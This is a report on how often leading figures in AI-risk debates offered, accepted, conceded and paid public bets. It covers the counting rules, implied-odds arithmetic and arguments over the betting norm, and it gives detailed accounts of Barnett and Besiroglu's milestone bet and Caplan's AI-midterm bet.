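# How often prominent AI risk figures made and honoured public bets, 2008 to 2026

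## What counts as a public bet, and whose bets are counted

A public bet on artificial intelligence (AI) is a wager between named parties, with published terms and a stake of money or a donation, on a claim about what AI will do. Economists, computer scientists and bloggers have made such bets since about 2008, mostly on blogs and forums. Many of them hold that anyone who makes a confident prediction should be ready to bet on it. LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk, describes itself as having a culture of betting. To measure how far the leading figures in that argument have acted on this norm, this report counts how many bets they offered, how many of those were accepted, how many have an outcome, and how many losers paid, from about 2008 to 4 December 2026.

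Most of the bets concern one of three disputes: when AI will match human abilities, whether it will transform the economy, and whether it could kill everyone. On the first, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, describes a gap of more than 69 years between the dates given for similar wordings in earlier work. Two people who want to bet on the date therefore have to agree on the wording first.

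The same review cites an expert panel whose median member expects AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040. That forecast leaves room for disagreement between people who expect AI to affect society about as much as electricity did and people who expect a far larger effect. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and about a quarter gave 25% or more. Only a tenth of the people invited replied, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, so the figures are a rough guide to opinion in the field.

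### From offer to payment

A bet usually starts with an *offer*. An offer is a public proposal to bet on a stated claim, whether or not anyone replies. It becomes an *agreed bet* once both sides have publicly accepted the terms.

Long Bets, a public registry of predictions launched in 2002, makes the same distinction. Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, anyone can publish a prediction for $50 and anyone can challenge it, but the challenge becomes a bet only when the predictor accepts the challenger and they agree on stakes of at least $200 each. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, an outside analysis of the registry, counted about 207 outstanding predictions and 29 registered bets in February 2017, though a fair number of the 207 were too vague or too close to expiry for anyone to bet on.

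Counting offers as bets can inflate a record. Caplan, an economist who has bet in public since 2007, published a list of 22 bets in 2016. He marked as won an offer of up to five $100 bets on whether the American bank rescue of 2008 would end in a shortfall. A reader asked whether anyone had accepted the offer, and whether a bet with no taker can be won. This report classifies it as an offer unless a taker is found.

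A *determined bet* is an agreed bet that has a clear winner before its closing date. The same list includes a bet on whether American unemployment would fall below 5% before September 2033, which was decided by 2016, when the rate had fallen below that level. It could only have ended early in that direction, because someone who bets that a thing won't happen can't win until the deadline. Bets that AI will pass some test by some year work the same way. Every determined bet of this kind is a win for the side that expected more from AI, so a tally taken before the deadlines will overstate that side's success.

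The parties or a judge then resolve the bet by declaring who won. At Long Bets, the bettors decide if both are alive and agree; otherwise the foundation does. Private bettors often have no judge, and their bets can pass the closing date without a loser. *A list of all my bets* includes a blogger's $100 bet against Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, that no program would beat professional players of the video game StarCraft in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar then beat two professionals, but perhaps only because it could issue commands faster than a human hand. The bet had implicitly assumed a fair match, and the blogger lists the result as "unclear". Another bet on the list, about air pollution, ended when both sides agreed that they had defined it too loosely.

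A *concession* is a public statement in which the loser admits the loss. It can come before the bet ends, as when Ted Seides, an investment manager, conceded a $1 million bet with Warren Buffett in May 2017, months before it was due to finish. An *honoured bet* is a lost bet that the loser has both conceded and paid, where a source confirms the payment.

That last condition is strict, because payments between individuals leave little trace. *a website to create bets with strangers*, a pitch for a betting app, points out that the winner of a casual bet has to trust the loser to pay. *Long Term Bets* (2019), a blog post, describes three arrangements: an agreement confirmed by email, a joint investment account, and Long Bets, which holds the stakes itself. The blogger mostly uses email, which is easy but which outsiders can't check. Public registries don't always show payment either. *Bets Registry*,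 a list of wagers between LessWrong members by gwern, Yudkowsky and colleagues, records that Eliezer Yudkowsky bet $25 against the discovery of the Higgs boson by 2014 and that evidence of the discovery appeared, but it doesn't mention payment. He may well have paid, but on that page alone the bet would count only as determined.

### The counting rules

A bet between two parties counts once, even if many posts discuss it or both parties are prominent figures. An open offer that five people accept counts as one offer and five agreed bets. Only bets about AI count, which excludes bets on the Higgs boson and American unemployment.

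A bet counts only if its parties are named and its terms are public. An account name is enough, since early LessWrong bettors often used nothing else, but an anonymous counterparty is not. *Open Thread 446*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, reports a $250,000 win on the origins of COVID-19 against a counterparty who prefers to remain anonymous. The count would exclude an AI bet of that kind, even one that large. It would also exclude one of the wagers on the StarCraft blogger's list, which has so far been published only as a cryptographic fingerprint of its text. Readers will later be able to use the fingerprint to check that nobody altered the terms, but until then only the parties can read them.

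*Unstaked forecasts*, meaning published probabilities with no counterparty and no money at risk, are tallied separately because they create no debt that someone could fail to pay. They may be more informative than bets, and someone who publishes a hundred of them takes a real risk with their reputation. A payment counts only if a source confirms it. Otherwise it is listed as unconfirmed, which does not mean that the loser defaulted.

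### Odds and implied probability

Suppose A stakes $100 that some event will happen, and B stakes $400 that it will not. If the event happens, A gains $400; if it doesn't, A loses $100. Writing p for the probability of the event, A's expected gain in dollars is

400p − 100(1 − p) = 500p − 100,

which is zero when p is 0.2. A breaks even at 20%. The quick way to the same figure is to divide A's own stake by the sum of both stakes, 100/500, and the result is A's *implied probability*. For B the division gives 400/500: B breaks even if there is an 80% chance that the event does not happen, which is the same 20% from the other side.

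So the bet makes sense for both only if A thinks the event is more than 20% likely and B thinks it is less likely than that. We can't infer from the bet how far either estimate is from 20%, because A would gladly take these odds whether A's estimate was 25% or 95%. If both think the event is 40% likely, B should refuse, and refusing would not be a sign of cowardice.

Time complicates the sum. Long Bets allows only even odds, so its implied probability is always 50%, but the stakes sit in a cautious fund for years and half the growth goes to the foundation. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* assumes that a stake there grows at 3% a year and would grow at 7% in the stock market. Over t years, a bettor who wants to raise more for charity than by simply investing the money then needs

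2p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t.

To be worth making, a two-year bet requires 54% confidence and a ten-year bet requires 73%. Beyond about 18 years, even certainty isn't enough. The growth rates are guesses, and the formula assumes that the bettor cares about the money. A programmer who wrote the original Long Bets software disputed that assumption in the comments under *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), arguing that people use the registry to test a view in public and that the publicity made Buffett's bet worthwhile for him.

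He has a point, and it weakens the inference from odds to beliefs. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment, difficulty of using bets*, a post on a statistics blog, lists several reasons why the odds someone accepts may not match what they believe. The winner may never be paid. The other side may know something the bettor doesn't, and its eagerness to bet is a clue that it does. Some people bet to make a point or for fun. A reader added that most of Caplan's opponents could spare the $20 or $100 at stake, so losing it was a small price for making a statement. An implied probability is best treated as a rough bound on what a person believed, and the smaller the stake, the looser the bound.

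### The roster

The count by person covers a fixed list of twenty leading figures: twelve who are concerned about AI risk and eight who are sceptical of the risk or of fast progress.

| Side | Name | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Concerned | Nick Bostrom | Philosopher, author of *Superintelligence* |
| Concerned | Stuart Russell | Computer scientist at Berkeley, co-author of a standard AI textbook |
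| Concerned | Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer of deep learning, Nobel laureate |
| Concerned | Yoshua Bengio | Turing Award winner, chair of the International AI Safety Report |
| Concerned | Max Tegmark | Physicist, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute |
| Concerned | Paul Christiano | Former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Concerned | Holden Karnofsky | Former executive director of the funder Open Philanthropy |
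| Concerned | William MacAskill | Philosopher, author of *What We Owe the Future* |
| Concerned | Daniel Kokotajlo | Founder of the AI Futures Project, formerly at OpenAI |
| Concerned | Scott Alexander | Author of the blog Astral Codex Ten |
| Concerned | Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX |
| Sceptical | Robin Hanson | Economist at George Mason University |
| Sceptical | Bryan Caplan | Economist at George Mason University |
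| Sceptical | Gary Marcus | Cognitive scientist, critic of large language models |
| Sceptical | Yann LeCun | Turing Award winner, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta |
| Sceptical | Melanie Mitchell | Computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute |
| Sceptical | Rodney Brooks | Roboticist, co-founder of iRobot |
| Sceptical | Arvind Narayanan | Computer scientist at Princeton, co-author of *AI Snake Oil* |
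| Sceptical | Steven Pinker | Psychologist at Harvard |

The "concerned" figures hold a wide range of views. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, from September 2026, reports that Hinton called a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", while Yudkowsky argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were on the horizon. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The sceptics' views also vary. Doubting that AI is dangerous is different from doubting that it will advance quickly, and a bet on one may reveal little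 about the other.

The twenty people on this list are an editorial choice, not the result of a ranking or survey, and another compiler could reasonably choose differently. Some knowledge of who had already bet influenced the choice. Caplan, for example, is famous for betting. The share of the twenty who have bet therefore does not estimate the share among AI researchers or commentators at large.

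Everyone else who has bet on AI, including Brundage and the StarCraft blogger, belongs to a second group. Their bets are worth recording, especially when the other party is on the roster. But this group has no fixed membership, and no betting rate can be calculated for it without knowing how many people could have bet and didn't.

### Why offers are hard to find

Any count of public bets will miss more offers than settled bets. An offer may be one line in a comment thread, a reply on social media or a private message, and its author can delete it, forget it or let later posts bury it. There seems to be no study of how many offers have been lost.

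Even the most careful bettors lose track of their bets. Caplan (2010), in *my complete bet*, admits that a student's inventory of his outstanding wagers included a couple he had forgotten. In his 2016 list, he asks readers to report omissions. One reader complained under the list that the site had removed a thread in which the reader had offered to take one of the bets. The editor replied that the comment was still there, and that the reader had lost sight of it when the thread dropped off the front page. Metaculus, a forecasting site, later built a series of questions around Caplan's wagers and had to go beyond his inventory to include some that he had only offered.

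The registries also have gaps. The one that gwern and colleagues maintain for LessWrong lists six bets and was last edited in May 2022. It omits the 2017 bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky on the end of the world, probably the best-known wager in the field. According to two commenters under *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, a prediction can stay on display at Long Bets after its author has turned down a willing challenger, with no record of the refusal. Such refusals are especially important to a count of betting behaviour.

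Settled bets are easier to find because the winner wants credit and so has a reason to talk about them. Caplan keeps a public page of his bets. In a post at Econlib, he promised to update it whenever he makes a new bet or an old one resolves, but that promise doesn't cover offers that never become bets. A reader of the statistics blog remarked that, as far as he knew, Caplan had never said how many bets he had turned down.

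If many failed offers have disappeared from the record, the share of offers that became bets will look higher than it was. The number of honoured bets is a minimum, because a loser who pays by bank transfer and never mentions it counts as unconfirmed.

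## What the betting norm asks, and who endorsed it

Refusing a bet is inconsistent only for someone who has said that people should bet. Writers who say this ask for different things, and a person can meet one demand but not another. *Accepting* means taking a fair bet when someone challenges a claim. *Seeking* means proposing bets without waiting for a challenge. *Paying* means conceding a lost bet and handing over the money.

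Accepting challenges to bet is easy for an obscure blogger, but a celebrity could face hundreds of them. Seeking bets takes effort and may still produce none, because the other side has to agree. Anyone who makes a bet has promised to pay if they lose, so they should pay whatever they think of betting in general.

Caplan's *The Bettor's Oath* (Econlib, 2012), modelled on the vows of the Night's Watch in *Game of Thrones*, covers both accepting bets and paying them. Anyone who takes the oath promises, when challenged, to bet on their words, refine them or recant. The last two options let them keep the oath without betting. If a researcher says that AI will replace most programmers by 2030 and a critic offers a bet at even odds, the researcher can decline and explain that they meant a 30% chance. They would break the oath by repeating the original claim without betting on it.

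The oath is less clear about whether people who take it must seek out bets. An oath-taker promises to "always put my money where my mouth is", but the specific promise to bet applies only when someone challenges them. Without a challenger, they need only weigh their words as if other oath-takers were listening.

The oath is stricter about payment than the definition of an honoured bet. Bettors must state any reservations when they make the bet, and the loser must admit defeat, pay promptly and never protest that they were "really right". Caplan put a 3% probability on something in the oath being wrong, and a reader asked him for odds of 32 to 1.

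### Statements of endorsement

Caplan learned to bet from Hanson, who himself proposed a market. Hanson dates the idea to the autumn of 1988 in *Idea Futures* (1996). In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he argued that academic institutions tend to reward scientists for being popular instead of right. His market would let scientists formally stake their reputations on disputed questions. He spent most of the journal version, *Could gambling save science?* (1995), on possible problems with the scheme, but still found it plausible.

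In such a market, people who think the price is wrong can trade and everyone else can read the price, so nobody has to answer a critic by name. Someone could support the market and still see nothing wrong with turning down a private bet. By 2013, though, Hanson was also defending bets as a test of what individuals believe. Several economists argued about this online that summer, and Caplan's contribution, *The Silence of the Bets*, lists Hanson among those who held that bets are a very good way to discover what people really think and who is right.

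In a post at Econlib (2016), Caplan wrote that he had thought only fools bet until he met Hanson, but that he now regarded intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs as "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". In another Econlib post (2017), he advised readers to stop following pundits who won't bet. On his blog, *Bet On It*, he explains that he chose the name because he had been strongly committed to making public bets for two decades.

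Yudkowsky's statements are weaker. In a comment under Caplan's 2017 post, he warned other readers against "being too smart to see the bloody obvious", which was that Caplan wins a lot of bets and that this means something important. That is an opinion about evidence and doesn't imply that anyone has a duty to bet. In another discussion, Yudkowsky told a commenter that "you have to bet at scalar odds". He was making a point about probability, that a person needs a number to express how strongly they expect something, though the wording sounds more like a demand. People who write about rational belief often talk of betting in this sense without any money in mind.

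The first major release from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, was *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. On its *About Us* page, the project tells readers of the scenario, "If you disagree about a forecast, we'd love to find a bet". This is a clear case of seeking bets, though the invitation covers only the project's own forecasts and leaves the terms open.

### Does a stake make exaggeration costly?

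The argument for the norm is that a stake makes exaggeration costly, agreeing on terms forces people to be precise, and anyone can check the result later. The first of these premises is the easiest to quantify.

Suppose a pundit says that an event is 90% likely but privately believes 60%. At the odds implied by the public figure, the pundit has to stake $90 to win $10. By the private estimate, the expected gain in dollars is

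0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 90 = −30.

A pundit who really believed 90% would expect to break even. More generally, someone who believes a probability p, states q, and bets at the stated odds for a total pot of S expects to gain S(p − q). Someone who exaggerates therefore expects to lose the size of the exaggeration multiplied by the pot. This is the reasoning behind the economist Alex Tabarrok's remark, in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), that a bet taxes people who don't mean what they say.

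But the tax is only $30, which is cheap advertising if a bold claim brings the pundit readers, speaking fees or a book contract. One reader of Caplan's 2016 post pointed out that $100 on a five-year bet puts at risk "one family dinner every half-decade". Tyler Cowen, an economist who had lost a bet on unemployment to Caplan, had already made a similar objection in *Bets and Beliefs*, where he said that Caplan's career was a much bigger bet than any of his wagers. Cowen added that, under Caplan's own theory of irrationality, people become more rational as their private stakes rise. If so, a very small bet should be a poor guide to what someone thinks on reflection.

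Defenders of the norm have two replies. One is that the real stake is embarrassment, because people usually forget bad predictions and a public bet makes sure that somebody remembers. The other is that people refuse even small bets. A reader of the 2016 post reported that it was hard to get anyone to risk $10, even on a claim they had called certain a moment earlier. Econlib (2013) reproduces an exchange in which someone asked why supporters of betting don't bet more, and Caplan answered that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling teeth". He might argue that they wouldn't refuse if the money were trivial.

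The reply about embarrassment is in tension with Caplan's oath. Anyone who takes the oath promises not to shame the loser when they win, and declares that the loser has far more honour than people who never bet. Another reader called this "freerolling", a gambler's term for a bet with something to win and nothing to lose. The criticism is partly fair, because being kind to losers makes people more willing to bet but also means they lose less if they exaggerated.

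The reply about refusals rests on the assumption that people turn down small bets mainly because they doubt their own claims. Scott Sumner, a monetary economist, disputed this at Econlib in December 2024. He doesn't care about winning $50, feels bad when he beats a friend, and would rather spend his time on novels and old Japanese films. He also knows that he would pay if he lost but can't be sure that a stranger would, which makes the bet worse for him. If the other side of an even-money bet pays up with probability r, an honest bettor needs a confidence of 1/(1 + r) to break even. If one loser in five defaults, that is 56% instead of 50%. The risk of default would be a good reason to decline a close bet but a poor reason to decline a bet on something Sumner thought almost certain, and his main reason for declining those is the aggravation.

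Larger stakes would make exaggeration more expensive, but they would also give people better reasons to refuse. Sumner would want to consult his wife before risking thousands of dollars of their joint savings, and he would turn down a bet that was only slightly in his favour. A defender of Caplan complained that critics dismiss small bets as meaningless and large ones as too risky, when they could always make a counteroffer. That's a good answer to someone who rejects every stake on principle, but Sumner says he might accept a sufficiently favourable bet.

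### Hedging and publicity

A bet can also mislead when both sides mean to pay. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), a blog post whose author otherwise likes the idea of betting, argues that people misjudge a wager when they ignore what else the bettor owns. For example, an engineer whose salary and shares depend on rapid progress in AI might bet that progress will stall, so that she gets some money if her employer fails. She would look like a sceptic even though she expects rapid progress.

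In *Some points on betting*, the economist Eli Dourado replied that people's portfolios don't reveal their beliefs either, because people own things they can't trade and rarely hedge everything they could. A bet creates an asset that is hard to construct any other way, so it adds information. Dourado seems right about most of the bets discussed here. The engineer could hedge her career only by betting a sum that mattered to her, since $100 won't replace a salary. The complaints that stakes are trivial and that bets are hedges therefore rarely apply to the same bet.

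Publicity is a more serious problem because it can affect bets of any size. A pundit who expects to lose $30 on a bet but values the attention at $50 still expects to gain $20 overall. Dourado accepts that bettors enjoy betting and take pride in it, and he counts this in betting's favour. The enjoyment and pride may well encourage more people to bet, but each bet then shows less about what the bettor believes.

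In 2012 Nate Silver, whose election forecasts the *New York Times* published, offered a critic a bet on Barack Obama's re-election. The newspaper's public editor raised a related objection, that the bet was inappropriate for a journalist and likely to help critics who wanted to portray him as partisan. Tabarrok answered that Silver should be happy to take either side at his own model's odds, and suggested tossing a coin to decide which. He also proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary this way and tell him which side he had only after the election.

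Tossing a coin to decide which side of the bet the forecaster takes removes any reason to favour one candidate, but it also removes most of the tax on exaggeration. A forecaster who exaggerates expects to lose S(q − p) on one side and gain the same amount on the other, so the average is zero however large the exaggeration. Honest odds still give the smallest swings in income, which matters to a forecaster who dislikes risk. Letting a well-informed opponent choose the side would be a better way to keep the tax.

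### What terms and results can show

The argument that betting makes claims more precise is stronger. To bet, two people have to agree on a date, a measure and a way to decide who won. A reader of Sumner's post said that friends who try to do this often find that they never disagreed. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post gave another example. In that reader's account, the economist Greg Mankiw criticised the Obama administration's forecast of economic recovery and offered to bet on it. Paul Krugman, who had attacked Mankiw's criticism, didn't respond. After events favoured Mankiw, Krugman said he had objected to the reasoning, not the conclusion. Negotiating a bet would have made this clear at the start. People can get the same benefit without money by writing down a precise claim and a probability, but an opponent with money at risk has more reason to look for loopholes.

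Some claims can't be turned into testable bets. A reader of the 2016 post argued that a young field may not yet have the concepts needed to state a testable prediction. Moral claims never become testable in this way. Conditional claims can, and the oath-taker promises to make conditional bets, but a bet on what happens if A occurs is cancelled if A doesn't. Much of the argument about AI risk is conditional. Nobody can test Yudkowsky's warning about superhuman AI unless someone builds it, and nobody could collect on a bet if the warning came true.

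Sumner's objection goes further, because he believes he knows how to prevent large swings in national income but not how to predict them. A betting record would test only his forecasting, which isn't the skill he claims. It would have the same problem for an engineer who knows how to make an AI system safer but has no idea when anyone will build the next one.

A yes-or-no bet also leaves out detail. A reader of Econlib's *bets beat the market epistemically* objected that most real questions have a range of possible answers. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2090 could both bet that it won't arrive by 2030, and both would win. Several bets on different dates would separate them, but few people take the trouble.

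Caplan thinks a single bet shows little about who is right. In his 2017 post, he wrote that someone who loses at 1,000 to 1 may only have been foolish about the odds and could still be right about the underlying issue. He gives more weight to a long record, comparing a single bet to a tennis match and a record to a tennis ranking.

How much a betting record shows depends on the odds. Someone guessing coin tosses has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting ten out of ten right. If each bet is 90% likely to win, the chance of ten straight wins is about 35%. Sumner, who admires Caplan's results, thought many of Caplan's bets were lopsided and his opponents had often taken foolish positions. The record still shows that Caplan can spot a foolish position, which is useful, but not that he could beat the best-informed people on the other side. Another reader objected that the wins covered many different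 subjects. Caplan's long record outside AI is therefore only weak evidence about his judgement of AI. Bets on AI often run for years, so few people can build a long record on that subject alone.

### Whether it is fair to expect everyone to bet

Many people object to betting for religious or social reasons unrelated to evidence. In *Accepting Betting* (2013), the blogger Jeff Kaufman described growing up as a Quaker and answering every proposed wager with "I don't bet". He found Tabarrok's argument strong but wasn't sure it outweighed a rule with generations of experience behind it. A reader of Caplan (2009) gave similar reasons for never having bet on the economy, politics or sport, and noted that some of the great religions consider betting evil. Another of Caplan's readers said that where betting is unusual, people may refuse simply to avoid antagonising their colleagues. Sumner compared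 the pressure to bet to boys daring another boy to pull a girl's hair and calling him a coward when he won't.

Defenders answer that the norm applies only to people who claim a lot. One suggested that Caplan should have aimed his insult at intellectuals who profess great certainty and then refuse to risk even ten dollars. That version is much easier to defend, and it fits the oath, which lets people refine or recant, but Caplan's slogan calls "people who don't bet" knaves.

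Another defender argued that someone who won't risk a little of their own money on a claim shouldn't ask the state to restrict other people's freedom because of it. This argument has some force against a pundit who says disaster is certain, but less against someone who puts the chance at 10% and thinks that is enough to justify regulation. That person can consistently refuse an even-money bet on the disaster. In principle they could bet at nine to one, but winning would be worth nothing if the disaster killed everyone.

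The norm could also harm the discussion it is meant to improve. One of the first readers of the oath worried about losing to better-informed opponents. Another replied that the answer is to make fewer claims. A third warned that an expert could argue badly on purpose to lure others into a losing bet. Cowen thought winning makes people celebrate when they should be examining their reasoning. In *The Silence of the Bets*, Caplan wrote that he wanted to separate serious thinkers from frivolous ones, not to see anyone humiliated. He hoped the frivolous ones would stop talking once people expected them to bet.

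That works only if most of the people who fall silent are frivolous. Sumner, Kaufman and anyone else with a religious or personal objection to betting would also have to fall silent or put up with being called frauds. A refusal is some evidence of bluffing if the claim was confident, the offer was fair and the refuser had no such objection, but it is weak evidence otherwise.

### Who has made a commitment

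Of the twenty figures on the roster, Caplan has made the fullest commitment to betting. By his own stated standard, he should accept fair challenges or modify his claims, look for bets, and pay without complaint. Kokotajlo's project invited bets on its forecasts, so it is fair to ask what he did when people replied. Hanson argued that bets reveal what people believe. If he made a confident claim about AI and refused a fair bet on it, he would be ignoring his own argument, but he wouldn't be breaking a promise as Caplan would. Yudkowsky's remarks commit him to little more than taking other people's betting records seriously.

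A link to someone else's invitation to bet doesn't commit a person to betting. Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, but the page that credits him for this attributes the content to Kokotajlo and three colleagues. It also lists Bengio, Marcus, Karnofsky and MacAskill among the many people who reviewed the text, but reviewing a forecast doesn't commit anyone to betting on it.

It is unclear whether Bostrom, Russell, Hinton, Bengio or LeCun ever endorsed the norm, so the count lists no position for them. All five have made public claims about AI, but predicting something isn't promising to bet on it, and without that promise their silence can't count as a breach. Any of them who did agree to a bet would still owe the money if they lost.

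## Bets whose outcome is known: who conceded and who paid

Only four AI disputes among well-known bettors and forecasters have so far produced a winner or come close, and a source confirms payment in just one.

### Seven milestones by 2026

In April 2022 a writer on LessWrong put the chance above 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, to raise the alarm. Matthew Barnett, who by early 2023 was studying AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven milestones would occur by a set deadline. Readers could choose even odds for 1 January 2026, or three to one in the pair's favour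 for 1 January 2030.

| Milestone | What the terms required | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | Above 80% in every subject | Reported met |
| A very large training run | 10^30 operations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices, for one model | Unclear |
| MATH, a set of competition-style problems | Above 90% without a calculator | Reported met |
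| APPS, a set of programming problems | Above 80% of the hardest group at the first attempt | Reported met |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that does the dishes | Under 1% errors, at close to human speed | Reported unmet |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Reported unmet |

The last column relies mainly on a reader who looked back at the argument three years later and wrote that the benchmark and mathematics milestones had all been met, but the two "real world" ones, presumably the robot and the car, had not. Nobody seems to have checked every milestone against the written terms, which were strict. OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, but Barnett pointed out that such an average could include a score below 80% in some subject. The terms also excluded any result from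 a model that had trained on the test questions. One reader cited a study as evidence that this had happened with MATH, and another replied that the altered problems in the study might have been harder.

Still, the pair would lose if any two milestones were met. The Olympiad milestone was met, so they could have won only if every other milestone had been missed, including all three benchmarks, which is very unlikely.

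Two people took the bet. Tomás B. put $500 against the pair's $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger put $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 one. To expect to at least break even, Helm-Burger needed to be 75% sure that two milestones would occur by 2030, while the pair needed only a 25% chance that they wouldn't. Barnett wrote at the time that he expected to lose to Helm-Burger but thought the odds were good enough to bet anyway, so his side of the bet did not match his forecast.

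A third reader also believed he had taken the bet, because he had replied to the offer saying he would. When he mentioned this in 2023, Barnett answered that they had never finalised anything with him. The reader accepted this and said he cared more about the forecasting than the money. With larger stakes, the misunderstanding could have led to a dispute over whether a bet existed.

Other readers objected to the odds, arguing that someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could consistently refuse a bet that required 50% or 75% confidence. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of human-level AI, so anyone who held the original view should have given them much more than a 30% chance. Another reader complained that the 2030 bet would tie up $1,500 for almost eight years to earn $500, a return of about 3.8% a year. But nobody held the stakes, so Helm-Burger could keep his money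 invested. The pair also offered to split the bet into a series of two-year contracts.

Within months, Barnett began to doubt he would win. In mid-2022, Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous best had been 6.9%. He downloaded the problems, found that many were routine exercises, and lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. Those were the break-even points, so by his own estimate neither bet still had any value to him. He promised to pay if he lost. A reader offered him another bet using a different test, but he declined because he didn't want to spend time finding a good one.

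By November Barnett thought he would probably lose. In a retrospective he reviewed each milestone and defended only the dishwashing robot. He had thought of MMLU as a hard test and hadn't noticed that scores were already on track to pass 90% within a few years. He was also surprised that so few people had wanted to bet against him. One reader wondered whether people who talked about short timelines really believed in them. Barnett instead thought that few of them had looked closely enough to see how weak the benchmarks were.

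Barnett conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He hadn't yet lost, and the first deadline was almost three years away, but he thought any win would probably be on a technicality. He had also said he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. He did not ask Besiroglu to join him, and Besiroglu conceded separately on 23 December.

One of the two winners accepted the early settlement and promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research. That winner later added a note that Barnett had paid, and then another that Besiroglu had too. The winner also reserved the right to reverse the decision and the payment if the world turned out unexpectedly well, which presumably meant slower progress in AI.

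This is good evidence of payment because it comes from the person who received the money. But it covers only one of the two winners, so one bet counts as honoured and the other as conceded, with payment unconfirmed. A reluctant loser would have had good reason to delay paying, since $500 invested in March 2023 at a return of 7% a year would grow to about $790 by January 2030.

The concession didn't settle the argument that had prompted the bet. One reader told Barnett that he should now accept the original forecast, which implied dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett replied that his median date for AI that does very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. For AI that radically transforms human life, it had moved only from about 2070 to 2047, because regulation, war or other setbacks could cause long delays. He had lost a bet about test scores, and he had always expected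 a long gap between high scores and large economic effects. His defence is reasonable, but it means the bet was a poor test of the view he most wanted to defend.

### Caplan's midterm exams

In his second bet, Barnett expected more from AI than Bryan Caplan did. In January 2023, Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics and marked its answers at 31 out of 100, a D. He thought this confirmed that enthusiasts were exaggerating. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett recalls that this reaction surprised him, since ten years earlier no program could have answered such exam questions coherently. He challenged Caplan to a bet, and Caplan accepted.

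Caplan set out the terms in *AI Bet!* (2023). By 30 January 2029 he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, allow it one attempt at each, and mark the answers as if a student had written them. If it gets an A or A-minus on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500, which he paid at the start, so only Caplan could still default. If death or incapacity prevents either man from complying, Caplan's heirs keep the money.

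Caplan is therefore both a bettor and the examiner. Because this is a conflict of interest, the terms let Barnett appeal to Tabarrok or another economist both bettors accept. The judge can replace a flawed or unfairly marked exam with an earlier one. If more than four exams are replaced, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back.

Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave its answers to the same exam 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest mark in his class. He wouldn't have been surprised by a C at that stage, and he had imagined an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He admitted that his forecasting method, assuming that new technologies nearly always disappoint, had failed.

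Barnett, who had bet on the AI, ran the exam separately and gave GPT-4 a 66, which was also an A. His mark was lower than Caplan's, but they were grading different sets of answers. On a question about credit markets and education, the model correctly answered "true" in Barnett's run and incorrectly answered "false" in Caplan's. Such variation matters because the terms allow only one attempt at each exam.

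Caplan suspected that GPT-4's training data included his blog post with model answers, though friends assured him that it didn't. He then tried the midterm from a new course, for which he had no earlier exams, and reported the result in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. One reader accused him of taking off points on a question about universal basic income because the answer conflicted with his politics, which would mean the score was too low.

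After the first of these two exams, Caplan had declined to concede, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. To see what that estimate implies, suppose that Barnett's chosen AI has the same probability p of an A on each exam and that the results are independent. The probability of at least five As is then

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶,

which is about 89% when p is 0.9. Caplan would win the other 11% of the time. His estimate was therefore roughly what someone would give who expected the AI to get an A nine times out of ten.

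In April 2023, after the second exam, he said much the same to The Guardian, that he would probably lose and was "just hoping to get lucky" (*This economist won every bet he made on the future*, 2023). He also said he had won all 23 of his bets that had finished by then. The interviewer told him that an AI had already got As on five of his six exams, but GPT-4 had taken only two.

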